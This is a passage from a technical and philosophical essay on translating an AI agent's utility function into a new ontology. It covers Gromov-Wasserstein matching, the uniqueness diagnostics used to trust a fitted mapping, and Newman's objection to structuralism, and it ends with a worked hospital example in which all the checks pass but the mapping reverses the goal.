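# Wrong mappings that pass uniqueness checks in value translation

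## Translating a goal through a learned mapping, and how uniqueness is checked

An artificial agent that plans needs a model of its surroundings and a goal. Decision theory usually represents the goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to every state the agent distinguishes, with higher numbers for more desirable states. The agent's ontology is the set of states or objects in which it describes the world. An agent that learns may replace its ontology with a better one. Its utility function then no longer applies, because it is defined on the old states. Value translation means rewriting the old utility function so that it applies to the new ontology.

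de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems*, gave the example of an agent schooled in classical physics whose goal is to hold a region of space at a certain temperature. The agent works out temperature from the movement of atoms. If it moves to a quantum model that contains no reference to atoms, the goal no longer picks out any states. The proposed remedy is a function φ (phi) that takes each new state to an old one. With U for the old utility function and x for a new state, the translated utility is

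U′(x) = U(φ(x)).

To value a new state, the agent looks up the corresponding old state and uses its utility. If φ gives probabilities over several old states, U′(x) is the expected utility. In de Blanc's test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to be in the right-hand end cell. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The fitted φ maps each end of the new corridor to the matching end of the old one, and splits the new middle cell between the two old inner cells with probabilities 0.503 and 0.496. The new utility is 1 at the right-hand end and 0 everywhere else, as one would hope. If the goal had been the second cell of the old corridor, the new middle cell would have received a utility of 0.503, a value that comes entirely from the mapping.

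U′ gets all its information about the goal through φ, so an error in φ distorts the agent's goal unless it confuses two states of equal utility. A planner heads for the state with the highest U′, so a single error can send it to the wrong place. If φ maps a worthless new state to the best old one, the agent may pursue the worthless state even if φ is right about 99 states out of 100.

The intended mapping pairs states that mean the same thing for the purpose at hand. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) formalizes this requirement. Two functions, λ̂ and λ, describe the same items in two ontologies. A linear ontology translation is a linear function Ψ that turns an item's first description into its second, so that Ψ(λ̂(ξ)) = λ(ξ) for every item ξ. Checking this condition requires items whose descriptions in both ontologies are already known. Often nobody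 has such a list, and φ has to come from the structure of the two ontologies alone.

### Learning φ from structure

De Blanc required that φ depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states, and fitted it by comparing what the same actions do in each model. A more common approach defines a distance between states within each ontology, such as the number of steps the agent needs to get from one to another, and compares these distances across the two ontologies. This doesn't require a distance between new states and old ones, which would be hard to define because there is no obvious distance between, for example, a quantum state and an arrangement of atoms. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes the method as matching relations rather than points.

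The standard score for such a match is the Gromov-Wasserstein objective. Let i and j stand for new states and k and l for old ones, and write D′(i, j) for the distance between two new states and D(k, l) for the distance between two old ones. The objective is

minimize over T: Σ (D′(i, j) − D(k, l))² · T(i, k) · T(j, l),

where the sum runs over all i, j, k and l. T is the transport plan, a table with one row for each new state and one column for each old state. The entry T(i, k) gives the amount of i's weight that goes to k. Entries cannot be negative, each row has to add up to the weight of its new state, and each column to the weight of its old state. With n equally weighted states on each side, every row and column adds up to 1/n. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity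 structures*, read each entry as the probability that one item corresponds to the other.

The squared bracket is a penalty. If i goes with k and j goes with l, then i and j should lie as far apart as k and l do, and the bracket measures by how much they fail to. The two T factors count the penalty only so far as the plan makes both matches. The total under a given plan is its residual. When the plan is a one-to-one mapping φ, the residual reduces to

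R(φ) = (1/n²) Σ (D′(i, j) − D(φ(i), φ(j)))².

One converts a plan back into a mapping by taking the largest entry in each row, or by dividing each row by its sum and treating the results as probabilities.

*Gromov-Wasserstein at Scale, Beyond Squared Norms* (Houry, Feydy and Vialard, 2026) states that, under mild conditions on the distances, the minimum is zero exactly when the two spaces are isometric, meaning that some mapping preserves every distance. More than one mapping may do so. Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues (2021) encountered this problem in a setting close to value translation, in *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*. They trained an agent to imitate an expert with a different body, and derived the agent's reward from the Gromov-Wasserstein match between the two behaviors. Their theorem covers tasks that are isometric copies of each other and guarantees a behavior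 isometric to an optimal one, which may be a rotated or mirrored version of the intended behavior. They name this as a limitation and add that, in practice, running the method with different random seeds turns up an optimal behavior. However, the distances cannot identify the successful seed, so someone has to recognize it by another standard, such as the task's own reward.

Finding the minimum is hard because the objective multiplies entries of T by each other, which makes it non-convex. For example, if each ontology has two states at distance 1, both one-to-one matchings give a residual of 0, but the plan halfway between them, which splits every state evenly, gives 0.5. In a convex problem, the halfway point could not score worse than the average of the two ends, and a solver that always moved downhill would reach the global minimum. Here such a solver can stop at a local minimum, where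 the residual is lower than for nearby plans but not the lowest overall. *Note on computational complexity of the Gromov-Wasserstein distance* (2024) shows that the problem is non-convex for any two finite spaces. Breitung, Gervens and Pörzgen (2026), in *Graph Distortion Distances, Gromov–Hausdorff and the Hardness of Gromov–Wasserstein*, proved that it is NP-hard, which means no fast algorithm solves every case unless P = NP. Many earlier papers had asserted NP-hardness without a correct proof.

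Soh (2026), in *A Note on the NP-Hardness on Quadratic Optimization over Doubly Stochastic Matrices*, gives a shorter proof for the squared penalty and reviews the solvers. The usual solvers return local or approximate solutions. Methods based on semidefinite programming often find the global minimum and certify it, but they require considerably more computation. De Blanc's hill-climbing program, which minimized a different score, also found several local optima from random starting values, and de Blanc kept the best of ten runs.

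### Three diagnostics of uniqueness

Without known pairs to test a φ fitted in this way, researchers usually decide whether to trust it by asking whether some other mapping would have fitted as well. Three checks, together called uniqueness diagnostics, test for this.

**Restart agreement** is the share of solver runs that end in the best mapping found. Each run starts a local solver from a random plan, continues until the solver stops, and records the mapping and its residual. *Gromov-Wasserstein and optimal transport* (Seyedi, Candelieri and colleagues, 2025) uses a procedure of this kind and keeps the solution with the lowest objective. When the share is high, people usually conclude that the search has reached the global minimum and that no other mapping competes with it.

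The number of restarts needed depends heavily on the problem. *Globally solving the Gromov-Wasserstein problem for point clouds* (2023) reports results for local search on point sets with near symmetries. The search needed an average of 64 random starts to reach the required accuracy with 100 points, 129 with 200 and 366 with 300. One run with 300 points needed 959. If each start has roughly a 1 in 366 chance of success, ten starts will find the minimum about 3% of the time.

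Houry and colleagues matched two poses of a body shape from 500 random starts and found 25 distinct local minima. These corresponded to exchanges of body parts, mainly reflecting left-right symmetry, and 82% of the starts ended at one of the eight best. More starts ended at the global minimum than at any other, and it was also the anatomically correct match. For another pair of bodies, however, where they wanted to transfer a texture from one surface to the other, they specified five pairs of landmarks, at the top of the skull and the tips of the limbs, so that the solver would start near the match they wanted.

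**A sharp plan.** Divide row i of the plan by its sum to get shares t(i, k), and compute the normalized entropy

H(i) = −Σ t(i, k) log t(i, k) / log m,

where the sum runs over k and m is the number of old states. H(i) is 0 when all the weight of state i sits on one partner and 1 when it spreads evenly over all of them. Averaging over the rows gives one number for the plan, and people read a low value as a sign that each state has a single clear partner. *Label Propagation Through Optimal Transport* (2021) turns normalized entropy into a confidence score in the same spirit: the algorithm labels a data point only if its score exceeds a threshold.

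A plan can also be sharp for reasons unrelated to uniqueness. Many solvers add an entropy term to the objective, which makes the computation easier and, as *Unsupervised Evolutionary Cell Type Matching via Entropy-Minimized Optimal Transport* (2025) explains, encourages smoother plans. Lowering the term's weight gives a sharper plan for the same two ontologies. The objective itself can also produce sharp plans. Vayer (2026), in *On sparsity, extremal structure, and monotonicity properties of Wasserstein and Gromov-Wasserstein*, considers two equally large sets of equally weighted points, with squared Euclidean distances on both sides and the squared penalty. The objective is then concave, and some optimal plan is always a perfect one-to-one matching, whether or not there are ties. The two-state example above has two such optimal plans, both as sharp as possible. So comparisons of sharpness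 make sense only at a fixed entropy weight, and a sharp plan from a single run is weak evidence about whether a tie exists.

The **steep residual** check compares the residual R of the best mapping with that of its rivals. The rivals can be mappings that exchange the partners of two states, then of several, or the other local minima that the restarts found. The check gives either the gap between the lowest and next-lowest residual or a slope, which is the rise in R per exchanged pair. People usually conclude from a large gap that the data determine the mapping and that small errors in the distances would not have changed it.

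*Limit Laws for Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment with Applications to Testing Graph Isomorphisms* (2024) reports an experiment small enough for an exhaustive search. It used distributions over graphs with seven vertices and started the solver once from each of the 5,040 ways of relabeling the vertices. There was a substantial gap between the smallest value and the next smallest. With 20 states there are more than 2 × 10¹⁸ one-to-one mappings, too many to try them all, so in most applications the gap can be measured only against the other mappings the search has found.

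Together, the diagnostics are good at exposing symmetry. Suppose a rearrangement s of the new states preserves every distance, so that D′(s(i), s(j)) = D′(i, j). Then applying s before φ leaves the residual unchanged, so every such s yields another mapping with the same score. De Blanc's corridor has this property if one keeps only the distances between cells and drops the sensors and actions that distinguished left from right, because reversing the corridor changes no distance. Half of the random restarts would then send the agent to the wrong end, and the disagreement between runs, along with a gap of zero, would reveal the problem. A rigid structure, whose only symmetry is leaving everything in place, cannot produce such ties. The diagnostics also catch near-ties, in which a rival mapping fits almost as well, and poor search, in which different starts keep ending in different places.

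### Three ways to end with a wrong mapping

A solver can return a wrong mapping because of a tie, a failed search or a score that favors the wrong mapping. *From Pairwise to Collective* (Yin, Mao and colleagues, 2026), which studies how to match image models to text models without any image-caption pairs, separates search failures from what it calls objective mismatch. In a search failure, the solver misses a better-scoring mapping that is also closer to the intended one. In an objective mismatch, the score ranks a wrong mapping above the intended one. In the three cases below, φ̂ is the mapping the solver returns and φ* is the intended mapping.

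| Error | Residuals | Response of the diagnostics |
|---|---|---|
| Several equally good mappings | R(φ̂) equals R(φ*), or nearly | Restarts disagree and the gap is close to zero |
| Search failure | Some mapping closer to φ* has a lower residual than φ̂ | Restarts scatter, and further ones may find the better mapping |
| Objective mismatch | R(φ̂) is lower than R(φ*) | Possibly none: restarts can agree, the plan can be sharp and the gap can be wide |

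The protection against search failure is partial, since every start may fall into the same inferior minimum. More starts or a certified solver will improve it, but neither helps with objective mismatch. A better solver only returns the wrong mapping more reliably, and a steep residual around φ̂ can mean that φ* fits badly. Yin and colleagues could tell a mismatch from a search failure because they had better mappings, obtained by other means, and could compare their scores with those of the wrong ones. A user who has only the two sets of distances cannot make that comparison, because R(φ*) cannot be computed without knowing φ*.

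Random noise alone can cause a mismatch. In *The Phantom Alignment Strength Conjecture*, Fishkind, Parker and colleagues (2021) asked how to tell in practice whether a match between two networks is the true one. To calculate alignment strength, their measure of fit, they count the connections on which the matched networks disagree, divide by the average count over all possible matches, and subtract the result from 1. When the two networks share only a weak signal, some matches have far fewer disagreements than average by chance, and the optimizer selects one of those. Fishkind and colleagues call such matches "optimal in the optimization problem, but meaningless as estimates" of the truth.

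The color study by Kawakita and colleagues shows that finding a best plan is weak evidence that the plan is correct. They took similarity ratings of 93 colors from people with typical color vision and matched them to ratings by two language models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and to distances in LAB, a standard color space. Each comparison used 500 runs, with different starting plans and entropy weights, and kept the plan with the lowest residual, so all three produced a best plan. Judged by color labels that the fitting never used, the best plan paired 91.4% of the colors correctly for GPT-4, 11.8% for GPT-3.5 and 4.3% for LAB, where guessing would give about 1.1%. LAB was not obviously a poor candidate, since with the colors correctly paired in advance, its distances correlated with the human ratings at 0.71, against 0.77 for GPT-4. Identifying which of the three errors spoiled the LAB match would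 require the residual of the correct pairing, in addition to the matching rates.

All three diagnostics depend only on the two sets of distances and the solver, while the intended mapping depends on what the states mean. A user who relies on the diagnostics to identify the intended mapping therefore has to assume that it is the one with the lowest residual. De Blanc's argument for something like this assumption is that both ontologies model the same reality, so each should resemble it, and they should therefore resemble each other. This is plausible where both ontologies preserve the same relations among the same things. It is much weaker where the new ontology leaves out relations that mattered in the old one or measures closeness differently, because the best numerical fit may then pair states with different meanings. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman had raised a more radical doubt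 about whether structure alone can settle what a description refers to. For a translated goal, the practical question is how much evidence a unique fit provides that the mapping is right.

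## What Newman's objection shows about unique mappings

Newman was responding to *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), in which the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that people know the physical world only through its effects on their perceptions. Russell assumed that different perceptions have different causes, so we can learn about the pattern among the causes from the pattern among the perceptions. When someone hears notes of different pitch, for example, the stimuli must also form a series, ordered by some character that corresponds to pitch. Russell wrote that "it is only structure that we can validly infer", so we don't know what that character is like in itself.

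Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, first defines what it means for two collections, each with a relation among its members, to have the same structure. They do if one can pair their members one to one so that two members of the first collection are related exactly when their partners in the second are. Newman's example is a group of people, some of whom know each other. A drawing with a dot for each person and a line between the dots of any two acquaintances has the same structure as the group, although the dots and lines are nothing like people and acquaintance. Such a pairing is a zero-residual mapping that preserves relations instead of distances.

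Russell's claim then amounts to saying that the external world has a certain structure W under some relation about which we know nothing else. Newman replied that this is true of any collection with the right number of members. Suppose four people form a ring, in which each knows two neighbors but not the person opposite. We can pair each person with a different object from a coin, a key, a spoon and a stone, in any way we like, and call two objects "related" exactly when their people know each other. The four objects then form a ring as well. This new relation is a definite set of pairs, which is all a relation has to be in Russell's logic, even though it may look contrived.

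Votsis (2003), in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, proves that the construction works for any structure. Given a one-to-one assignment from the first collection into the second, we can define, for each relation on the first, a relation on the second that holds among objects exactly when the original holds among their partners. The assignment then preserves every relation, and the only requirement is that the second collection has enough members. So if we know only that the world has structure W under some relation or other, we know nothing about it except how many things it contains.

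Newman considered whether Russell could answer the objection by counting only "real" relations and excluding "fictitious" ones, whose only property is that they hold between the pairs they hold between. This doesn't help, because we can name the objects with Greek and Latin letters so that "denoted by letters of different alphabets" is a real relation with the desired pattern. Russell couldn't count only important relations either, because someone who knows only the relations' pattern can't compare their importance. Newman concluded that we need to know the relation itself. If we know what it means for two events to be close in space and time, then learning that events have structure W under that relation is informative.

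Russell accepted the criticism in a letter of April 1928, which *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter* (Demopoulos and Friedman) quotes at length. In it he calls the structure-only claim "either false or trivial" and explains that he had always assumed some relations that hold among both perceived and unperceived events. Landini (2017) disputes the usual reading of the letter, arguing in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* that a crucial "not" is missing from the published text.

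### Free and fixed relations

Newman's objection does not refute the uniqueness diagnostics. It shows that if nothing fixes the relations among the target states, suitable relations can be chosen to make any one-to-one mapping fit perfectly. Too many mappings then fit, whereas the diagnostics are supposed to fail by picking out a single wrong one.

The diagnostics start with two sets of distances that are already given. Newman's objection doesn't apply to this case, because he accepts that we can make important statements about the structure set up "by a given, definite, relation". With 20 states on each side, a mapping has zero residual only if all 190 distances agree. Most pairs of metrics have no such mapping, so finding one is a nontrivial discovery. If the structure is rigid, the mapping is also unique.

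Isaac (2019) makes a similar point about mathematics in general in *The Allegory of Isomorphism*. Whether two structures are isomorphic depends on which relations the mapping has to preserve. The whole numbers and the fractions can be paired one to one, so they match if only the number of elements matters. They don't match in order, because there is always another fraction between two fractions but no whole number between 2 and 3. In Isaac's view, the charge of triviality no longer applies once the relevant relations are specified.

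Newman's objection has less force when even some of the terms are fixed. Philosophers often discuss it using Ramsey sentences, which restate a scientific theory by replacing each theoretical term with "there is some relation such that" and leaving the observational terms as they are. A blog post, *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013), points out that such a sentence requires the theory to agree with observation, so it states more than how many things exist, contrary to a common claim. In Demopoulos and Friedman's version of the objection, a consistent theory whose observational consequences are all true has a true Ramsey sentence, provided there are enough objects. In value translation, a state whose partner is already known acts much like an observational term, because it rules out every mapping that gives the state a different partner.

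### A target metric for every mapping

Newman's construction does bear on the diagnostics if one applies it to the choice of metric. Let X be a set of n source states with a rigid metric d, and let Y be a set of n target states. For any one-to-one mapping π (pi) from X onto Y, define a metric on Y by

d_π(u, v) = d(π⁻¹(u), π⁻¹(v)).

The distance d_π between two target states is the distance d between their partners under π. This only renames the points, so d_π is a metric and is as rigid as d.

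Under d_π, π is the only one-to-one mapping with zero residual. Each of the n! choices of π gives a different target metric, and a different mapping has zero residual under each one.

**Proof.** By definition, d_π(π(i), π(j)) = d(i, j) for all source states i and j, so π has zero residual. Now let σ (sigma) be any one-to-one mapping with zero residual under d_π. Then

d(i, j) = d_π(σ(i), σ(j)) = d(π⁻¹(σ(i)), π⁻¹(σ(j)))

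for all i and j. So applying σ and then undoing π preserves every distance in X. Since d is rigid, this rearrangement leaves every state in place, and σ = π. Finally, if π and ρ (rho) gave the same metric, both would have zero residual under it, so π = ρ. There are n! one-to-one mappings from X onto Y, and therefore n! metrics. ∎

The proof depends on the structure being rigid, meaning that it has no symmetry except the identity. A ring of four has eight symmetries, so the 24 ways of assigning four people to four objects produce only three different rings, and eight mappings tie for each ring. The diagnostics would detect this tie. A rigid structure with four members produces 24 different metrics, each with one perfect mapping, so the diagnostics would find no tie.

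The diagnostics also give the same readings for all n! metrics. Write τ (tau) for the rearrangement that applies σ and then undoes π. The residual of σ under d_π is

R(σ) = (1/n²) Σ (d(i, j) − d(τ(i), τ(j)))²,

which depends on π only through τ. As σ runs through all the mappings, τ runs through all the rearrangements of X, so the full list of residuals is the same whichever π one started from. The gap between the best mapping and the next best is therefore the same, and so is the rise in residual when two states exchange partners. For transport plans, replacing one of these metrics with another only reorders the columns of the table. This leaves the entropy of each row unchanged, and random restarts that don't favor particular columns reach the best plan equally often.

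If the intended mapping is one-to-one, exactly one of the n! metrics singles it out. For someone who considers all the metrics equally likely, a perfect set of readings has a 1 in n! chance of belonging to the intended mapping. On average, the mapping found would pair one state correctly, however many states there were, and it would have a 1 in n chance of identifying the most valuable state. The result also holds if the two ontologies exchange roles, so it covers an agent that keeps its old metric and learns a new one. The next section works through an example with three states.

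However, an agent learns its metric from data, so the metric is not arbitrary. If both ontologies come from experience of the same world, a metric that fits the intended mapping is much more likely than one that scrambles it, and experiments have found that separately trained models often share much of their geometry. The result proves that perfect diagnostics are compatible with any mapping, but it does not show how often wrong mappings occur in practice, which depends on how the two metrics came about.

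Searching over metrics weakens this protection. A user who tries many network layers or distance measures and keeps whichever fits best is partly back in Newman's case, where the relations can be chosen freely. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a related worry about the evidence that large models are converging on a shared picture of reality. If structural similarity is the only standard, larger models may look better aligned simply because they offer more opportunities for accidental alignment. Judging how surprising a good fit is therefore requires knowing how many comparisons were tried.

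### Is an empirical structure enough?

Votsis defends Russell by arguing that a fact can be informative even if mathematics guarantees something similar. By arithmetic, 133 and 123 make 256, but someone who counts two piles of objects and finds 256 in total has still learned something about those objects, and a mistake in the count could matter. Similarly, set theory supplies every possible structure, but we learn from observation which ones the observed relations have.

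This is a good answer to the charge of triviality, and it explains why a match between two measured metrics counts as evidence. But it doesn't remove any of the n! metrics, because an agent could arrive at each of them by measurement. Votsis concedes that observation and structure can only reduce the number of unintended interpretations, and argues that realists can accept the rest. That may be reasonable for someone who wants to know what science can tell us about the world, but it is harder to accept for a translated goal, because swapping the partners of a good state and a bad one in the mapping changes what the agent does.

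*Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* (Lutz 2017) distinguishes two readings of Russell that fit the n! result closely. On the first, we know only that some relations exist that make our theory true, which amounts to knowing the number of objects. On the second, we know a structure up to isomorphism, which is far from trivial. We then know how the objects are related, but not which object is which. All n! target metrics are isomorphic to d and to each other, so someone with this second kind of knowledge knows everything the metrics have in common. They lack only the identity of the objects, which value translation depends on.

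Demopoulos and Friedman, who revived Newman's objection in 1985, stress that the problem remains even when we know which objects the theory is about. In the n! result, too, both sets of states are known from the start. They conclude that structure and observation don't determine the intended interpretation, which must come from a background theory. Votsis replies that this only moves the problem, because, as the philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued, the terms of the background theory need interpreting in turn. This regress is less serious for value translation. The intended mapping is relative to a purpose, so it is enough that the people who set the goal can recognize some of the states the goal concerns.

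Russell's own theory contained another way to choose among the mappings. As Votsis summarizes it in *The Upward Path to Structural Realism*, the external objects are the causes of our perceptions. Causation therefore pairs each perception with an object, and the shared structure is additional to that pairing. This would defeat the n! result, because a causal link can identify π without comparing distances, using information from outside the two metrics. An agent would need to know, for instance, that a state in the old ontology and a state in the new one are responses to the same event.

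### Natural relations

Another response is to restrict which relations count. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap ran into nearly the same difficulty as the n! result in *The Logical Structure of the World*, published the same year as Newman's paper. He wanted to define a basic relation by its structure alone, but saw that any one-to-one rearrangement of the elements produces another relation with the same structure. He proposed admitting only "founded" relations, which correspond to something natural that can be experienced, and treating "founded" as a basic concept of logic. Demopoulos and Friedman reject this because whether a relation is natural is hardly a matter of logic.

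David Lewis developed the idea further in reply to Hilary Putnam, who had argued that almost any consistent theory is true under some interpretation of its words, so an ideal theory could not be false. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, credits Newman with anticipating the argument. For Lewis, every set of pairs is a relation, but only some relations are natural, meaning they reflect objective similarities and differences. Natural relations are more eligible to be what our words refer to. "Green" is more eligible than "grue", a word that applies to green things examined before a certain date and to blue things not examined before then. Eligibility comes in degrees, and the best interpretation balances it against making the theory true.

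In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis (1983) applies the same reasoning to what a person believes and wants, which is close to value translation. Suppose we interpret someone by assigning probabilities and desirability scores to possible worlds. The interpretation fits if, according to it, the person's behavior is always reasonable given their evidence. Now take two worlds in which the person has the same evidence and behaves the same way, but one is pleasant and the other is horrible in places the person never observes. Swapping the two worlds' probabilities and scores leaves the fit unchanged. So for any sensible interpretation, there is another that fits equally well in which the person values horrible things. Lewis concluded that interpretation also needs a presumption in favor of natural contents, such as wanting a long life rather than wanting a long life unless one was born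 on a Monday.

Lewis's restriction is the best of these answers to the n! result, because it would exclude most of the metrics. For an arbitrary π, d_π usually has no better description than "the distance between the partners under π", which is about as natural as Newman's relation between letters of different alphabets. Other defenses of structural knowledge seem to need a similar restriction. Yudell (2010), in *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism*, argues that one attempt to avoid such a restriction, by adding phrases such as "it is physically necessary that" to the theory, in effect reintroduces it. *Cosmology as Representation* (2026) restricts structure to informational and inferential features that one can specify independently of any single ontology. Such a criterion can distinguish between the n! metrics only if it uses more than the distances, because any quantity computed from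 unlabeled distances is the same for all of them.

The same limitation makes natural relations hard to use as a check, because judging whether a metric is natural requires knowing how it was produced and what it measures. Lewis didn't need to solve this problem. Putnam had objected that any proposed constraint on reference is just more theory, itself open to endless interpretations. Lewis answered that the interpretation has to conform to the constraint itself, and that it can do so whether or not anyone can find out what the constraint is. This may explain how words refer, but someone deciding whether to trust a translated goal still needs evidence that the constraint holds in that case.

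A preference for natural relations may also leave more than one candidate. Newman noted that even if we could separate important relations from trivial ones, we would need evidence that the important ones don't also produce rival structures. He added that experience with familiar objects suggests they do. For example, we could reasonably relate the rooms of a building by walking distance or by similarity of appearance, and these relations could favor different mappings. Goals also tend to concern things that are only moderately natural, such as cats and books, which Lewis connects to fundamental physics through long chains of definitions. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that many ordinary words may need "grue-like" definitions in terms of what is fundamental. If so, a strong preference for natural relations could give a translated goal a different meaning from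 its original words.

### Does the objection apply to language models and brain data?

In *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements*, Li, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2023) argue that Newman's objection does not apply to their results. They compared how language models represent words with brain scans of people reading or hearing the same words. In the best cases, a scan mapped into the model's space had the right word among its ten nearest neighbors about 25% of the time. With the larger of their two vocabularies (1,291 words), guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time. Li and colleagues point out that they compare two specific relations, the nearest-neighbor graph in the model and the one in the scans, rather than just asserting that some matching relation exists. They regard these two as the same relation, which is the remedy Newman proposed.

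They are right that their finding isn't trivial, but using the same rule on both sides doesn't exclude any of the n! metrics. If we shuffle the word labels on the model's vectors, the rule "connect each word to its nearest neighbors" still applies and produces a relabeled graph with the same structure. Newman's remedy requires closeness to mean the same thing on both sides, which a shared formula can't guarantee.

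The evidence against a shuffled mapping comes from another part of the experiment. Li and colleagues knew which word each scan belonged to, and used about 950 of these labelled data points to learn the mapping. In one method, they fitted a rotation to a small set of known pairs and tested it on held-out words. A mapping to the wrong words would have failed that test, however well its geometry matched. So the study supports the claim that the two geometries correspond under the intended pairing, but not the claim that geometry alone is enough to identify that pairing.

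Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, makes the stronger claim that sufficiently similar geometries can be aligned without known pairs, and that this gives language models a weak form of reference. The similarity is second-order, meaning that a model's vector for "dog" need not resemble a dog, or anyone else's representation of one, as long as it stands in similar relations to the vectors for other words. This is compatible with the n! result, provided training tends to produce metrics that agree under the intended pairing.

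Two models can agree in this way even about a word that refers to nothing real. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* gives the example of "dragon", which lies close to "serpent" and "monster" in English, and the corresponding Portuguese words are also close together. De Blanc expected two ontologies to resemble each other because both resemble the same reality. With dragons, the resemblance has to come from similar ways of talking, yet the mapping between the words is still correct. A translation needs the relations behind the two metrics to have a common source, but that source need not be the physical world.

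## A worked example in which every check passes and the mapping is wrong

Suppose a hospital uses an artificial agent to plan treatment for infections. The agent's old model describes patients by their symptoms and has three states: healthy (A), mildly ill (B) and severely ill (C). A mild infection feels closer to good health than to severe illness, so the distances are

AB = 1, BC = 2, AC = 2.5.

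The agent then learns a new model from blood tests. Its states a, b and c are the same three conditions in the same order, so the intended mapping pairs A with a, B with b and C with c. In a blood test, however, a mild infection looks more like a severe one, because both raise the same markers. The learned distances are

ab = 2, bc = 1, ac = 2.5.

Neither model contains an error. Both use a sensible measure of closeness, but a mild infection is nearer to good health in one and nearer to severe illness in the other. Both structures are rigid, since no rearrangement of three points preserves three different distances. The new metric is one of the six given by the previous section's construction for three states, but here it comes from an ordinary choice of measurement.

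Even a few outliers far from the other points can also change the pairwise distances enough to spoil a match, as Gong, Nietert and Goldfeld (2025) point out in *Robust Alignment via Partial Gromov-Wasserstein Distances*. Their method leaves a fraction of the weight on each side unmatched so that it can exclude outliers. It estimates the clean data's residual well when the corrupted share is safely below a third, but has no meaningful guarantee at a third or above. One bad state in a model with three equally weighted states is enough to reach that limit.

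### Scoring the six mappings

Three states allow six one-to-one mappings. The table lists the new partners of A, B and C under each mapping and the squared difference for each pair of states. Each total counts every pair once, so multiplying it by 2/9 gives the residual R defined earlier.

| Partners of A, B, C | AB | BC | AC | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c (intended) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| c, b, a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
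| b, c, a | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| a, c, b | 2.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 3.5 |
| b, a, c | 1 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 3.5 |
| c, a, b | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 | 4.5 |

The mapping (c, b, a) fits perfectly even though it exchanges good health and severe illness, while the intended mapping comes third. Expanding the squares shows that the intended total exceeds the reversed one by 2(ab − bc), so the choice between them depends only on whether b is closer to a or to c, and symptoms and blood tests disagree about that.

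A user who doesn't know the intended mapping would now run the three diagnostics.

**Restart agreement.** Best-improvement swap search is a simple solver that starts from some mapping and repeatedly makes the exchange of two partners that lowers the total most, stopping when no exchange lowers it. From (a, b, c), (b, c, a) and (c, a, b), it reaches (c, b, a) in one exchange. From (a, c, b) and (b, a, c), it takes two exchanges, passing through (b, c, a). The sixth start is (c, b, a) itself, where the search stops at once. All six starts therefore end at the same wrong mapping.

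The optimal transport plan is sharp. It is a permutation, so each state sends all its weight to one partner, and the plan's normalized entropy is 0, the best possible value. Splitting a new state between two old ones would make the residual positive, because the objective would compare the new state's distance to itself, which is 0, with the distance between the two old states, which is at least 1. Only a one-to-one mapping can therefore reach a residual of 0, and only one mapping in the table does.

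The residual is steep, with a total of 0 for the winner and 0.5 for the runner-up. If the new distances ab and ac are off by e₁ and e₂, the runner-up's total exceeds the winner's by 0.5 + e₂ − e₁, whatever the error in bc. With errors of up to 0.1, the runner-up still trails by at least 0.3 and the other four mappings by at least 1.6. The winner would change only if some error reached 0.25.

All three diagnostics have passed, and the user also has a residual of exactly zero. Now let the old utilities be U(A) = 10, U(B) = 0 and U(C) = −10. The fitted φ takes a to C, b to B and c to A, so

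U′(a) = −10, U′(b) = 0, U′(c) = 10.

The intended values are 10, 0 and −10. The translation reverses the goal exactly, so an agent that maximizes U′ would try to make patients severely ill.

Hedging between the two best mappings wouldn't help the agent, because the runner-up, (b, c, a), also pairs a with C. The agent would still rank good health last. A doctor who recognized that a is good health could reject both mappings, as could someone who compared the same drug's effects in each model.

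### Why restarts and certificates miss the error

Restarts differ only in where the search begins. Every run uses the same distances and score, so any bias in the score affects all of them equally. Agreement between runs is therefore evidence about the search, but not about whether the score is biased.

*Estimation Contracts for Outlier-Robust Geometric Perception* (Carlone, 2022) gives an example from robotics in which consistent measurements lead to a wrong answer. A robot can estimate its own motion by tracking points in a camera image. If a large object moves in front of the camera, most of the points may lie on that object. Those points are consistent with one another, so an estimator that looks for the largest consistent group will report the wrong motion.

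How often restarts agree also depends on the solver. In the hospital example, a mix of two mappings has a higher total than either mapping alone. The plan halfway between the winner and the runner-up has a total of 1.25, compared with 0 and 0.5 for the mappings themselves. A solver that moves gradually through mixed plans can therefore stop at any of the six mappings, and its restarts would agree less often than those of swap search. But the usual practice is to keep the run with the lowest residual, which selects (c, b, a) if any run finds it.

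A global solver avoids this dependence on starting points. *Globally solving the Gromov-Wasserstein problem for point clouds* describes one that tracks the residual of the best mapping found so far and a lower bound on the residual of any mapping. It raises the bound by solving a series of simpler problems and stops when the two values almost meet, which certifies that no mapping fits noticeably better. With 2,000 points in the plane, this took an average of 460 seconds. Local search produces no such bound, so for the comparison the experimenters had to use the known optimum to decide when to stop it, which is impossible in practice.

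Certificates are useful when the search fails to find the best mapping. The same study matched images of virus particles that look nearly the same after certain rotations. Local search often settled on a wrong rotation, whereas global solutions led to groupings of the particles that agreed better with an expert's. The global solver also found the correct orientation when it matched one particle to itself, but there the correct mapping had to have a residual of zero because both sets of distances came from the same object.

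The hospital example gives no such assurance, although its certificate is even simpler. A sum of squares can't be negative, so a total of 0 is the global minimum. The certificate is valid, but the mapping is wrong. *TEASER* (2020), a paper on certified methods for aligning three-dimensional point sets, notes more generally that an optimal solution "is not necessarily a 'good' solution", where good means close to the truth.

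### Why sharpness depends on the solver's settings

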